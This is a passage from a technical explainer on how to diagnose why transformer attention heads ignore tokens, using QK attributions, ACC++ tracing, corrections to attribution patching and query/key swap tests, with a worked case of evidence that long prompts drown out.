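where W is the product of the head's query and key matrices. With rotary encoding, W also depends on the distance between the tokens. Kamath and colleagues call the individual terms QK attributions. Their parts are sparse-autoencoder features, a bias, and an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

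The numbers below are invented. They describe a head that attends from a colour word back to "banana". Each term is relative to its average over ordinary keys.

| Part of the query | With the "banana" feature | With the "noun" feature | With the rest of the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| "yes-or-no question" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Bias and error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
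| Total | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Several terms raise the score for "banana", but the negative colour term cancels them. The total of 0 therefore looks as if the head had no response to the token at all. If the colour were yellow and that term were +3, the score would be 6. With a sink at 12, the token's weight would be near zero either way (0.000006 or 0.0025), so the difference would not be visible in the attention map.

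Unless we subtract the ordinary keys' average, terms that are the same for every key could rank highest, even though they cancel in the softmax.

Real heads have many more terms, and several can work independently. After a first mention of "Aunt Mary Sue", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a "Mary" feature in the query pairs with a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the query pairs with the same feature in the key. The cross terms between the two pairings were weak, so a token could lose one match and still score well above ordinary keys.

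### Heads that respond to agreement or contradiction

Kamath and colleagues call the heads that give "banana" a lower score when the colour is red concordance heads. They also found discordance heads, in which the signs are reversed, so pairing red with "banana" raises the score and pairing yellow with "banana" lowers it. On the yellow prompt, a discordance head gives "banana" a lower score because the colour fits the fruit, so a low score does not always reflect a mismatch in meaning.

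The same heads seem to check arithmetic. In "18+5=23", the query at "23" has a feature for numbers spaced five apart. This feature's pairing with "5" raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores. If the prompt has "6" instead of "5", the effects reverse.

In the steering test on the yellow prompt, the concordance heads' attention to "banana" fell while the discordance heads' attention to it rose, so the answer's change from yes to no can't be attributed to the lost attention alone. In further tests, scaling the output of even one head of either type could flip the answer. Flipping a "no" to "yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than flipping a "yes" to "no" through discordance heads. The researchers suggest that the model may need several checks to succeed before it accepts a statement, but only one clear contradiction to reject it.

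### Explaining the gap to a rival

Kamath and colleagues point out that their method explains scores but not the competition between positions that turns those scores into attention. It gives the terms for every visible key, including negative terms, but it can't automatically pick out the inhibitory effects that matter, so someone has to look for them by hand.

For a single strong rival r, the same algebra offers a more direct comparison:

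s_r − s_j = q · (k_r − k_j) / √d

This gap can also be split into contributions from feature pairs. In row A, the sink leads the token by 6. Suppose the query's bias contributes 8 more to the sink's score than to the token's, and the content features contribute 2 more to the token's. The content then favours the token, but a nearly constant advantage for the sink outweighs it. If the content features accounted for the whole gap, the analyst would instead look for what this query has in common with the sink. This method doesn't work well for dilution, because no single gap explains the loss of weight to thousands of rivals.

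### Testing for one suspected feature

An analyst who already suspects a particular feature can avoid training autoencoders by using the method Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They collect two groups of query-key pairs, one where the key matches the query on the feature and one where it doesn't. For each group they average the outer product q kᵀ, a table of each query entry multiplied by each key entry. They then subtract one average from the other, which cancels whatever the groups have in common. A singular value decomposition of the difference, which breaks the matrix into pairs of directions ranked by strength, gives the directions in which queries and keys encode the feature.

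They first tested this on a small attention head that had to match two known variables. The method recovered how many dimensions each variable used, as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the head packed the variables into shared directions, and the method could no longer separate them cleanly.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, the researchers studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, corresponded to a single direction. The researchers took the keys of a requested item and another item and swapped their components along those five directions. This moved attention to the other item, far more than swapping along five random directions did. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so these heads also use something else.

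In a second task, each prompt listed nine objects and their boxes, as in "the jam is in box Z", and ended with a question about one object. Some heads matched boxes by both the object's place in the order and its identity. Lee and colleagues split each score into an order part, an identity part and an unexplained remainder, and found that some wrong boxes scored well on one part. For an ignored token, a split like this can show a partial match that the total score hides.

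The swaps change two keys at once, so attention can move because the ignored token's score rises, because its rival's falls, or both. To tell these apart, the analyst can edit one key at a time and recompute the softmax after each edit. The method also finds only the features that someone has thought to contrast. When two features overlap in the query, the split between them depends on which one the analyst removes first.

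### ACC++: tracing the signals behind an attention weight

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that uses one run of the model to trace attention back to the earlier components that caused it. ACC++ improves on an earlier method, attention-causal communication (ACC). It starts from a head, a query token and a key that receives a high weight, and analyses the query side and the key side separately.

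The query token's vector is the sum of what the initial embedding and earlier heads and feed-forward layers added to it. ACC++ also uses singular value decomposition to split the head's matrix W into pairs of directions, at most 64 in GPT-2 small. A *candidate signal* is what one component adds along one direction. Each candidate contributes some amount to the score of every visible key, and these contributions sum to the full row of scores.

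The next step ranks the candidates by their effect on the weight after the softmax. ACC++ uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up small effects along a path instead of measuring a single slope. The path scales all the scores together from zero, where every key has an equal weight, up to their actual values. With p_k(t) for the weight of key k at point t on the path, and C_ik for what candidate i adds to that key's score, the candidate's attribution to the weight of key j is

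IG_i = ∫ p_j(t) · ( C_ij − Σ_k C_ik p_k(t) ) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The bracket compares what the candidate adds to key j's score with the weighted average of what it adds across all keys. A candidate that raises every key's score equally correctly gets an attribution of zero.

ACC++ then removes the candidates one by one, starting with the highest attribution, and recomputes the softmax after each removal. It stops when the key's weight falls below c/n, where n is the number of visible keys and c is between 1.5 and 2.5. The removed candidates are the explanation for the attention. Repeating the process on the heads that sent those signals builds a graph of the model's computation for that prompt. The trace ends at feed-forward layers because ACC++ does not identify what caused them to write a signal.

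Removing a candidate on the key side means removing what a component writes along one direction from every visible token at once. The procedure can therefore detect a signal that matters because it changes a key's score relative to its competitors' scores.

The two methods produce graphs of very different sizes. In the name task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the pronoun task, it has to choose a pronoun of the right gender.

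| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

The reduction in graph size varies more than the 2 to 10 times that Franco and colleagues give in their summary. Pythia's graph for the name task has only 1.6 times fewer nodes, while Gemma's graph for the pronoun task has 115 times fewer edges.

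The smaller graphs overlap with circuits from earlier research about as well as ACC's do, and removing the selected signals affects the name task much more than removing random ones. Both results suggest that the graphs aren't smaller simply because they're missing something.

### Turning the method round for an ignored token

ACC++ explains attention that a token receives. Row A has 100 visible keys, so with c = 2.5 the threshold is 0.025. The studied token's weight of 0.0025 is already below that, so the procedure would stop before removing anything.

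An older version, in Franco and Crovella's *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), excludes the sink case by leaving out attention to the first token. It also analyses a head only where the head gives one token more than half its attention. Its rule for separating signal from noise discards inhibition, because it treats the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and keeps only positive terms in the explanation.

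To explain missing attention, the analyst would have to run the removal in the opposite direction, starting with the candidates that lower the token's weight most and stopping when the weight rises above a target. The analyst would also need a separate candidate for each key position, because removing a component's signal from all keys at once can't show whether it lowered the studied token's score or raised the sink's.

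Removal also can't reveal a signal that was never written, and changing direction doesn't help. In row B, the token may score like an ordinary key because no earlier component wrote the feature that the head responds to. A trace of that prompt won't show the missing feature either, so finding it requires a second prompt in which the feature is present.

### Why gradients mislead at near-zero weights

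Many tools estimate a component's importance from gradients, which give the effect of a very small change. For the weight of token j, the derivatives with respect to its own score and a rival's score are

∂a_j/∂s_j = a_j (1 − a_j)  and  ∂a_j/∂s_r = −a_j a_r

Both contain the weight a_j, so they are close to zero when it is. The table compares them with integrated gradients along the path that ACC++ uses. The integrated gradients are split by key, with the reference score set to 0.

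| Quantity | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative, token's own score | +0.0025 | +0.0025 |
| Derivative, sink's score | −0.0025 | −0.0019 |
| Integrated gradient, token's own score | +0.136 | 0 |
| Integrated gradient, sink's score | −0.144 | −0.0075 |

The plain derivatives are tiny and barely distinguish the rows, but the integrated gradients separate them. In row A, the token's score adds a good deal of weight and the sink removes it, while in row B the token's score adds nothing. The two values in each row sum to −0.0075, which is the token's actual weight minus an even share, so the total alone doesn't distinguish the rows. Setting the reference to 0 is essential, because adding a constant to every score would change how the total divides among the keys.

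*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradients can also vanish at large weights. If two keys each have half the attention and identical values, lowering one score moves weight to the other key, so the output stays the same. Lowering both scores is necessary to see that the keys matter. The proposed fix is to recompute the softmax at a higher temperature when calculating gradients, which flattens the weights.

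This remedy would also help with rows A and B, although Edin and colleagues did not design it for ignored tokens. Halving all the scores makes the derivative for the token's own score about four times as large in row A as in row B.

### Attribution patching and its corrections

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another, as Konda did, and needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the change in each component's output by a gradient. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all components.

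Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this approximation often misses important queries and keys, because the softmax is nearly flat where a weight is close to 0 or 1. In row A, for example, if another prompt's key would raise the token's score from 6 to 16, the gradient predicts that the token's weight will rise by 10 × 0.0025, or 0.025, but it actually rises to 0.98.

The first correction recomputes the softmax with the new query or key to get the true change in the attention weights, and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In a test of Pythia-12B on a city-related task, this correction accounted for most of the improvement. The second correction addresses components whose direct effect nearly cancels their indirect effect through later layers. It repeats the estimate,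 blocking the gradient at a different layer each time.

The gradient for the rest of the model can still be wrong. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how later layers respond, not from the patched component. They add the second-order term of the approximation, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the component's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives. One can divide a larger change into several steps and compute a new correction at each.

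They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model, name task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

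A one-step correction can fall short, as in Row A. If the output of interest is the token's weight, adding the second-order term raises the predicted increase from 0.025 to about 0.15, still far from 0.98. Zhang and Wang's reliability score would at least flag the problem. It divides the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate, which gives about 5 here, well above their suggested cut-off of 0.3.

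Zhang and Wang call the 2024 corrections structurally incomplete because they are local, but their experiments don't establish this for queries and keys. They patched whole heads and feed-forward components, left the 2024 method out of their main comparison, and based their argument about local curvature on feed-forward neurons. They also found that the method of Edin and colleagues was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings, though that method aims to estimate the joint effect of several changes rather than the effect of one.

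For a single head, none of these approximations is needed. Recomputing the softmax with a different query or key costs almost nothing.

### Swapping the query, the key and the rivals separately

The analyst needs a second prompt in which the same head attends to the token, with the relevant tokens at the same positions. The attention weights depend on the query, the studied token's key and the rival keys, and the analyst can replace each of these in the first prompt with its counterpart from the second, one at a time. The value vectors are left unchanged so that the edit affects only where the head attends.

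The table gives idealised results for four possible causes, starting from row A.

| Replaced in the first prompt | Cause in the query | Cause in the token's key | Cause in the rival keys | Query and key both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Query | 0.98 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Token's key | 0.0025 | 0.98 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Rival keys | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.79 | 0.0025 |
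| Query and token's key | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0025 | 0.98 |

A new query changes every score in the row, so how far the token and the sink each score above ordinary keys has to be measured again after each swap. If the rival keys are the cause, replacing the sink's key alone and then the others helps identify which ones are responsible. Swaps between prompts of equal length can't test whether a longer prompt dilutes the token's attention, because the number of rivals stays the same.

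The last column of the table arises because the score is a product. Writing Δq and Δk for the changes in the query and the key between the prompts,

s′ − s = ( Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk ) / √d

The final term appears only when both the query and the key change. A head might attend to a name only if the query matches names, and swapping only one of them would not reveal that.

Edin and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. An input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient's separate estimates for the query and the key add up to 360. The joint swap is therefore worth running even when one of the single swaps has a clear effect.

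Once the analyst knows which of the three is responsible, the same method can trace the cause one step further back. If the query is responsible, the analyst can replace each earlier head's contribution to it, one at a time, and see which replacement restores the attention. Each replacement should change only this head's query, because changing the shared vector would also affect other heads. The separate effects may not add up, because some contributions may matter only in combination and the model's normalisation step rescales their sum.

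### The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small solves the name task. Heads they called name movers attend from the last token to a name and copy it to the output. Earlier heads reduce the name movers' attention to the name that appears twice. In the sentence about Mary and John, a name mover such as head 9 in layer 9 (counting both from 0) therefore attends mainly to "Mary" and gives the first "John" almost no attention.

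A suitable second prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". It is the same length as the first prompt and differs in one word. The causal mask makes part of the swapping test unnecessary, because a token's key depends only on that token and the ones before it. The keys of the first "Mary" and the first "John" are therefore identical in both prompts. If the ratio of attention between these two names changes, the cause has to be the query at the last token. Keys from the changed word onward can differ, but they can only raise or lower the attention on both names by the same factor.

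This still leaves open whether the repeated "John" lowers the score of the first "John", raises that of "Mary", or does both. A third prompt, in which Anna gives the drink, provides a neutral comparison because it repeats neither of the first two names. If the first "John" has a smaller lead over the ordinary keys in the original prompt than in the Anna prompt, the earlier heads lowered its score. If its lead is the same and the lead of "Mary" is larger, they raised the score of "Mary" instead.

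Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace the signals in the sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which should continue with "Kelly". Four heads write a feature to the "Kelly" token, which an automated labelling step described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 6 in layer 8 writes the same feature to the final "to". The name mover's query at "to" then matches the key at "Kelly" on this feature.

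Franco and colleagues describe head 6 in layer 8 as suppressing "Jack". The mechanism they describe fits rival dominance at least as well, because a feature shared by the query and Kelly's key raises Kelly's score, which doesn't establish that Jack's score falls. ACC++ can't tell the two explanations apart, since it ranks signals by their effect on one key relative to all the others. Comparing both names' scores with those of ordinary keys would show which is right.

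When the answer is the first name in the pair rather than the second, the trace shows more general features for parallel structure instead. The signals that reach the name mover's query in the two orders point in partly opposite directions. This complicates the comparison between the Mary and John prompts, because changing the giver also changes whether the answer comes first or second. Swapping the query between them may therefore bring in a different mechanism as well as undo the original one. The Anna prompt is the safer comparison because it doesn't switch the roles of the two names.

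The feature descriptions are uncertain. Language models wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had descriptions that were judged to fit better than chance.

The best choice of second prompt also depends on the model. GPT-2's traces for the name task fall into two groups according to the order of the names. Pythia-160M's traces group by wording instead, for example whether a sentence opens with "While" or "Then". A comparison for Pythia should therefore keep the wording fixed, even if the order of the names has to change.

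## A worked case: evidence ignored in long prompts

A model that correctly answers a question from a one-page document may miss the same fact in a hundred-page document. Either the fact matches the question poorly, in which case rewording the question may help, or other text outscores it, in which case removing that text may help.

### Same length, different filler

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the length of a prompt from its content. Each prompt contained one piece of evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu put the evidence at a random depth and filled the same surrounding positions with either neutral or competing text. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler reused the evidence's template with other codes and with nouns drawn at random from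 a list of 51.

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. With competing filler of the same length, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Liu tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Four lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler, at least up to 4,000 tokens. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

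Most of the drop in performance came from competing statements that happened to give the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without such a conflict and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. When Liu inserted up to five statements about other nouns, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variance in how much the log-probability of the right code fell, compared with a prompt that holds only the evidence and the question.

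A conflict also makes the question unanswerable, because nothing in the prompt shows which of the two codes is correct. The table compares Qwen2.5-1.5B's mean loss at 2,048 tokens with the loss of a model that splits its probability equally among the codes given for the river.

| Conflicting statements | Mean loss | Loss from an equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
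| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

The measured losses are larger, but a model that arbitrarily gave one code most of the probability would also have a larger loss than one that divided it equally. With one conflict and 90% on the chosen code, its average loss would be 1.20. At 32,768 tokens the average prompt has about 50 conflicts, so guessing among the river's codes would be right only about 2% of the time. The accuracies of 0.11 to 0.21 therefore show strong competition, but they don't show that the model overlooked a fact it could have identified.

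### What falling attention leaves open

Liu also selected the eight heads that attended most to the evidence when the prompt contained nothing else, and measured how much of the final token's attention in those heads still went to the evidence when filler was present. The average share fell from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31 with competing filler. Across 126,473 trials with prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, and the logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained about 32% and length 2% to 3%. Without conflicts, attention explained only 2% to 10%, so the relation depends largely on the prompts with no single right answer.

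New rivals alone could produce a fall of this size. Suppose the evidence has 60% of a head's attention, and three conflicting statements with the same score as the evidence are added to the prompt. The evidence's share drops to 21%, even though its score has not changed. Prompts of 2,048 tokens contained 3.2 conflicts on average.

However, Liu measured attention weights rather than scores and did not intervene on attention. A fall in weight from 0.60 to 0.25 lowers the log-odds by 1.5. The rivals' total may have grown by a factor of 4.5, or the evidence's contribution may have shrunk by the same factor. Competing text can shrink that contribution through earlier layers, because statements before the evidence can alter its key and statements anywhere in the prompt can alter the final query. A stronger attention sink would also lower the evidence's share, because Liu left the sink in the total.

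Four additions to the experiment would show what moved:

- Put the same few unrelated sentences in the neutral and the competing prompt, and measure the evidence's score against them in both. If only the rivals changed, the evidence's lead stays the same.
- Place the evidence before all the filler, so that its key is identical in both prompts and any change in its lead must come from the query.
- With the evidence in the middle, swap the query, the evidence's keys and the rival keys between the prompts one at a time.
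- Mask the conflicting statements in the selected heads, at the final token only, and compare the effect on the answer with that of zeroing their values.

### Why hiding the filler misleads

Hiding all the filler from attention seems like a simpler test, since it removes every rival at once. According to Liu, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) masked the distracting tokens but kept counting their positions, and accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that length alone hurts performance. Liu repeated the test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and two models lost 11 to 18 percentage points.

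In the code task, masking numeric filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The evidence was equally far from the question in both versions, so distance alone cannot explain the drop. Liu attributes it to long gaps between visible tokens, which do not occur in training. The effect varies between models and was much smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

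An analyst who masked all the filler in every layer could therefore misdiagnose the failure. The model would still answer wrongly with no rivals left. This would look like a failed match, even though the model answers correctly when the neutral filler is left unmasked. Replacing the suspected rivals with unmasked neutral text of the same length is a safer test of the whole model.

Neutral text also needs checking. On MMLU, adding 4,096 tokens of ordinary neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, but adding the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

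### A question that shares no words with the fact

In Liu's task, the question repeats the wording of the evidence. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed this help by building a benchmark in which the question and the fact share as few words as possible. In an example cited in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), an otherwise irrelevant prompt says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

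*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 30.6% to 4.0%.

The low starting point suggests a poor match, but the further decline is harder to explain by mismatch alone. A fact that scores no higher than ordinary text would get almost no attention even at 4,000 tokens, so a longer prompt could reduce it only slightly. A weak match that longer prompts dilute would explain both. If a token scores 7 above the ordinary keys and has no other rivals, it gets 22% of the attention among 4,000 of them but 3% among 32,000. With a lead of 13, its share falls only from 99% to 93%. A larger lead could also explain why neutral filler was harmless in Liu's task, where the wording matched.

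Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, found some evidence that a match remains. They divided NoLiMa prompts into chunks, averaged the keys in each chunk, and separately averaged the queries in the question. In an otherwise unmodified language model, the right chunk could be identified from the dot products of these averages more often than by chance.

They then trained a small selector that passes only the most promising chunks to the model. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 24.83%. Removing other text helped, but about three quarters of the answers were still wrong. The selector may have missed the fact, or the model may have failed to link it to the question. Testing the model on the fact and the question alone would distinguish these explanations.

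*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* instead adjusts the rotary position encoding to suit the question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Position may therefore be part of the problem, although raising the fact's attention score would help whether the match failed or rivals were stronger. These accuracy figures do not show how a head scored the fact, so the main reason to call NoLiMa a case of mismatch is how its questions were written.

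### One strong rival or thousands of weak ones

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model to read a collection of documents and identify the one that answers a query (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*). On MS MARCO, a set of web searches, the model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents (about 950,000 tokens).

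In layer 19, the right document's contribution to the attention output shrank from 0.91 of the output's length to 0.01. In the six heads that carry most of that layer's retrieval signal, median attention on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, a drop of 7.94 in log-odds.

Gollapudi and colleagues call the collapse attention dilution, but by their calculation, having 20 times as many documents accounts for only log 20, or 3.00, of that drop. The other 4.94 comes from the right document's score falling relative to the rest. Dilution in the narrow sense therefore explains about 38% of the drop.

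The model's design rules out changes in the right document's keys as a significant cause of the remaining 62%. Each document attends only to itself, and its position numbers restart from zero, so its keys do not depend on the other documents. The document's code does change with the size of the collection, but a check showed that this moves the score by at most 0.17. The fall in the right document's highest raw score, from 25.3 to 13.9, must therefore come almost entirely from the query, which earlier layers build while attending to the whole collection.

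The added documents were also stronger rivals. The largest collection contained 24 misleading passages chosen for each query. The smallest held the right answers to all 400 queries plus 100 randomly chosen documents, so it contained on average only about 0.25 misleading passages per query. Applying the query vectors from the small collection to the key vectors of the large one would show how much of the 4.94 comes from the new rivals and how much from the changed query vectors.

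The ranking of documents also points to strong rivals. Under pure dilution, the right document would still have the highest score. With 500 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked it first for 98% of queries, but with 10,000 this happened for only 8%. (The paper's main results table gives values near 100% for the same measure, which contradicts its detailed analysis.)

Weak rivals also lowered accuracy. When the researchers let later layers attend only to the 256 documents that scored highest in layer 16, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 18.8%. The shortlist kept the strongest rivals, so the gain must have come from removing weaker ones.

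In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept prompts at 128,000 tokens but replaced irrelevant filler with stronger rivals, passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, the first 10% of such passages caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. They proved that attention on the right passage falls most steeply at first, because the first strong rivals add to a softmax denominator that is still small. But 10% of a prompt this long is roughly 100 passages, so the result does not show that one or two are enough to cause a large loss.

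The number of rivals also affects the strength of the best one, since a larger collection is more likely to contain a high scorer by chance. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that N rivals have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that the evidence's score has a fixed upper limit. Let b be the score at which one rival alone pushes the evidence's weight below the level the model needs, and a₀ the most accuracy the model can have below that level. Accuracy is then at most

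a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)^N

Φ(b/σ) is the probability that one rival scores below b, so its Nth power is the probability that all N do. To keep accuracy high, the evidence's score must grow roughly as σ√(2 log N), which is 3.7σ for a thousand rivals and 5.3σ for a million.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the proof counts only the strongest rival. With σ = 1 and a million rivals, the log-sum-exp of their scores is about 14.3, far above the highest single score, so dilution across all the rivals is a larger obstacle than the strongest one. A few top rivals take most of the weight only when σ exceeds about √(2 log N).

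Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumptions on Gemma-3-4B, using the attention given to 20 to 100 distracting sentences, and rejected the normal distribution. In Llama-3-8B, the highest standardised scores were 93% to 97% of √(2 log N), and they consider the formula a useful approximation. But at such small N, it overestimates the highest score expected from a normal distribution. The highest of 100 normal scores averages about 2.5, while the formula gives 3.0, so Llama's figure of 2.96 suggests more extreme rivals than the theorem assumes.

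In their behavioural tests, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy stayed at 100% with 400 sentences of generic filler. When one of 50 distracting sentences repeated the evidence with a different number, accuracy fell to 67%, and with two such sentences it fell to 33% (15 trials each). These questions have the same flaw as Liu's conflicts, since guessing among the numbers given would score 50% and 33%. In another test, 300 records shared a template but named different characters, so only one answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89% and GPT-4.1 scored 97%, while both scored 100% when the records were unrelated. Competition can therefore cause errors on answerable questions too, but the effect was much smaller, and only Claude's drop was statistically significant.

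### Diagnosing one prompt

This example and its numbers are invented. A maintenance log of 30,000 tokens begins with "Pump 4 was replaced on 12 March". Near the end it says "Pump 7 was replaced on 3 June". A user asks when Pump 4 was replaced, and the model answers "3 June".

The analyst first checks that the log contains no other date for Pump 4, because a conflict would make the question unanswerable. Then the analyst gives the model only the first sentence and the question. The model answers "12 March", so it can connect the sentence to the question. If it had failed here, competition in the long prompt could not be the whole explanation.

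The analyst next runs a control prompt, replacing the sentence about Pump 7 with neutral text of the same number of tokens. The model answers correctly again, so length alone is not the cause. The analyst picks a head that attends strongly to "March" in the control and reads its scores at the final token, where the model starts its answer. Scores are relative to ordinary keys from unrelated entries, and the head's sink scores 12 in both prompts.

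| Prompt or edit | Score of "March" | Strongest rival | Log-sum-exp of rivals | Weight of "March" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 12 | sink, 12 | 12.2 | 0.46 |
| Original | 9 | "June", 14 | 14.1 | 0.006 |
| Original, "June" masked | 9 | sink, 12 | 12.2 | 0.040 |
| Original, "June" and sink masked | 9 | ordinary keys, 0 | 10.3 | 0.21 |
| Original, with the control's query | 12 | "June", 14 | 14.1 | 0.10 |

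In the original prompt, "March" still scores 9 above ordinary keys, which gives it about 8,100 times the weight of each one, so this is rival dominance. Masking "June" alone raises the weight on "March" only to 0.040 because the sink then takes most of the attention. With both "June" and the sink masked, the 30,000 ordinary keys together still take 79%, so there is some dilution as well.

The log-odds fall by 5.0 from the control, of which 2.0 comes from the higher total of the rivals and 3.0 from the lower score of "March". The fact is at the start of the log, so its key is the same in both prompts and the lower score must come from a change in the query. Inserting the control's query confirms this by restoring the score to 12. The analyst then replaces the earlier heads' contributions to this query one at a time. Suppose one head copies information about Pump 7 to the final token, and replacing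 its contribution restores the score. The sentence about Pump 7 then reduces attention to "March" in two ways, by adding a strong rival and by changing the query so that it matches the key of "March" less well.

To check that this head affects the answer, the analyst masks "June" and the sink in this head and measures the log-probability of "12 March", then repeats the measurement with the values of those two keys zeroed instead. If only masking makes the right date more likely, and the effect disappears when an unrelated value replaces that of "March", the head's low attention to "March" was keeping usable information out of the answer. If neither edit has an effect, the analyst repeats the test on all the heads that attend to "March" in the control.

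The diagnosis also predicts which repair will work. Cutting 29,000 tokens of unrelated entries but keeping the sentence about Pump 7 would leave the weight of "March" at about 0.006 if the scores stayed the same. Replacing that sentence raises the weight to 0.46.
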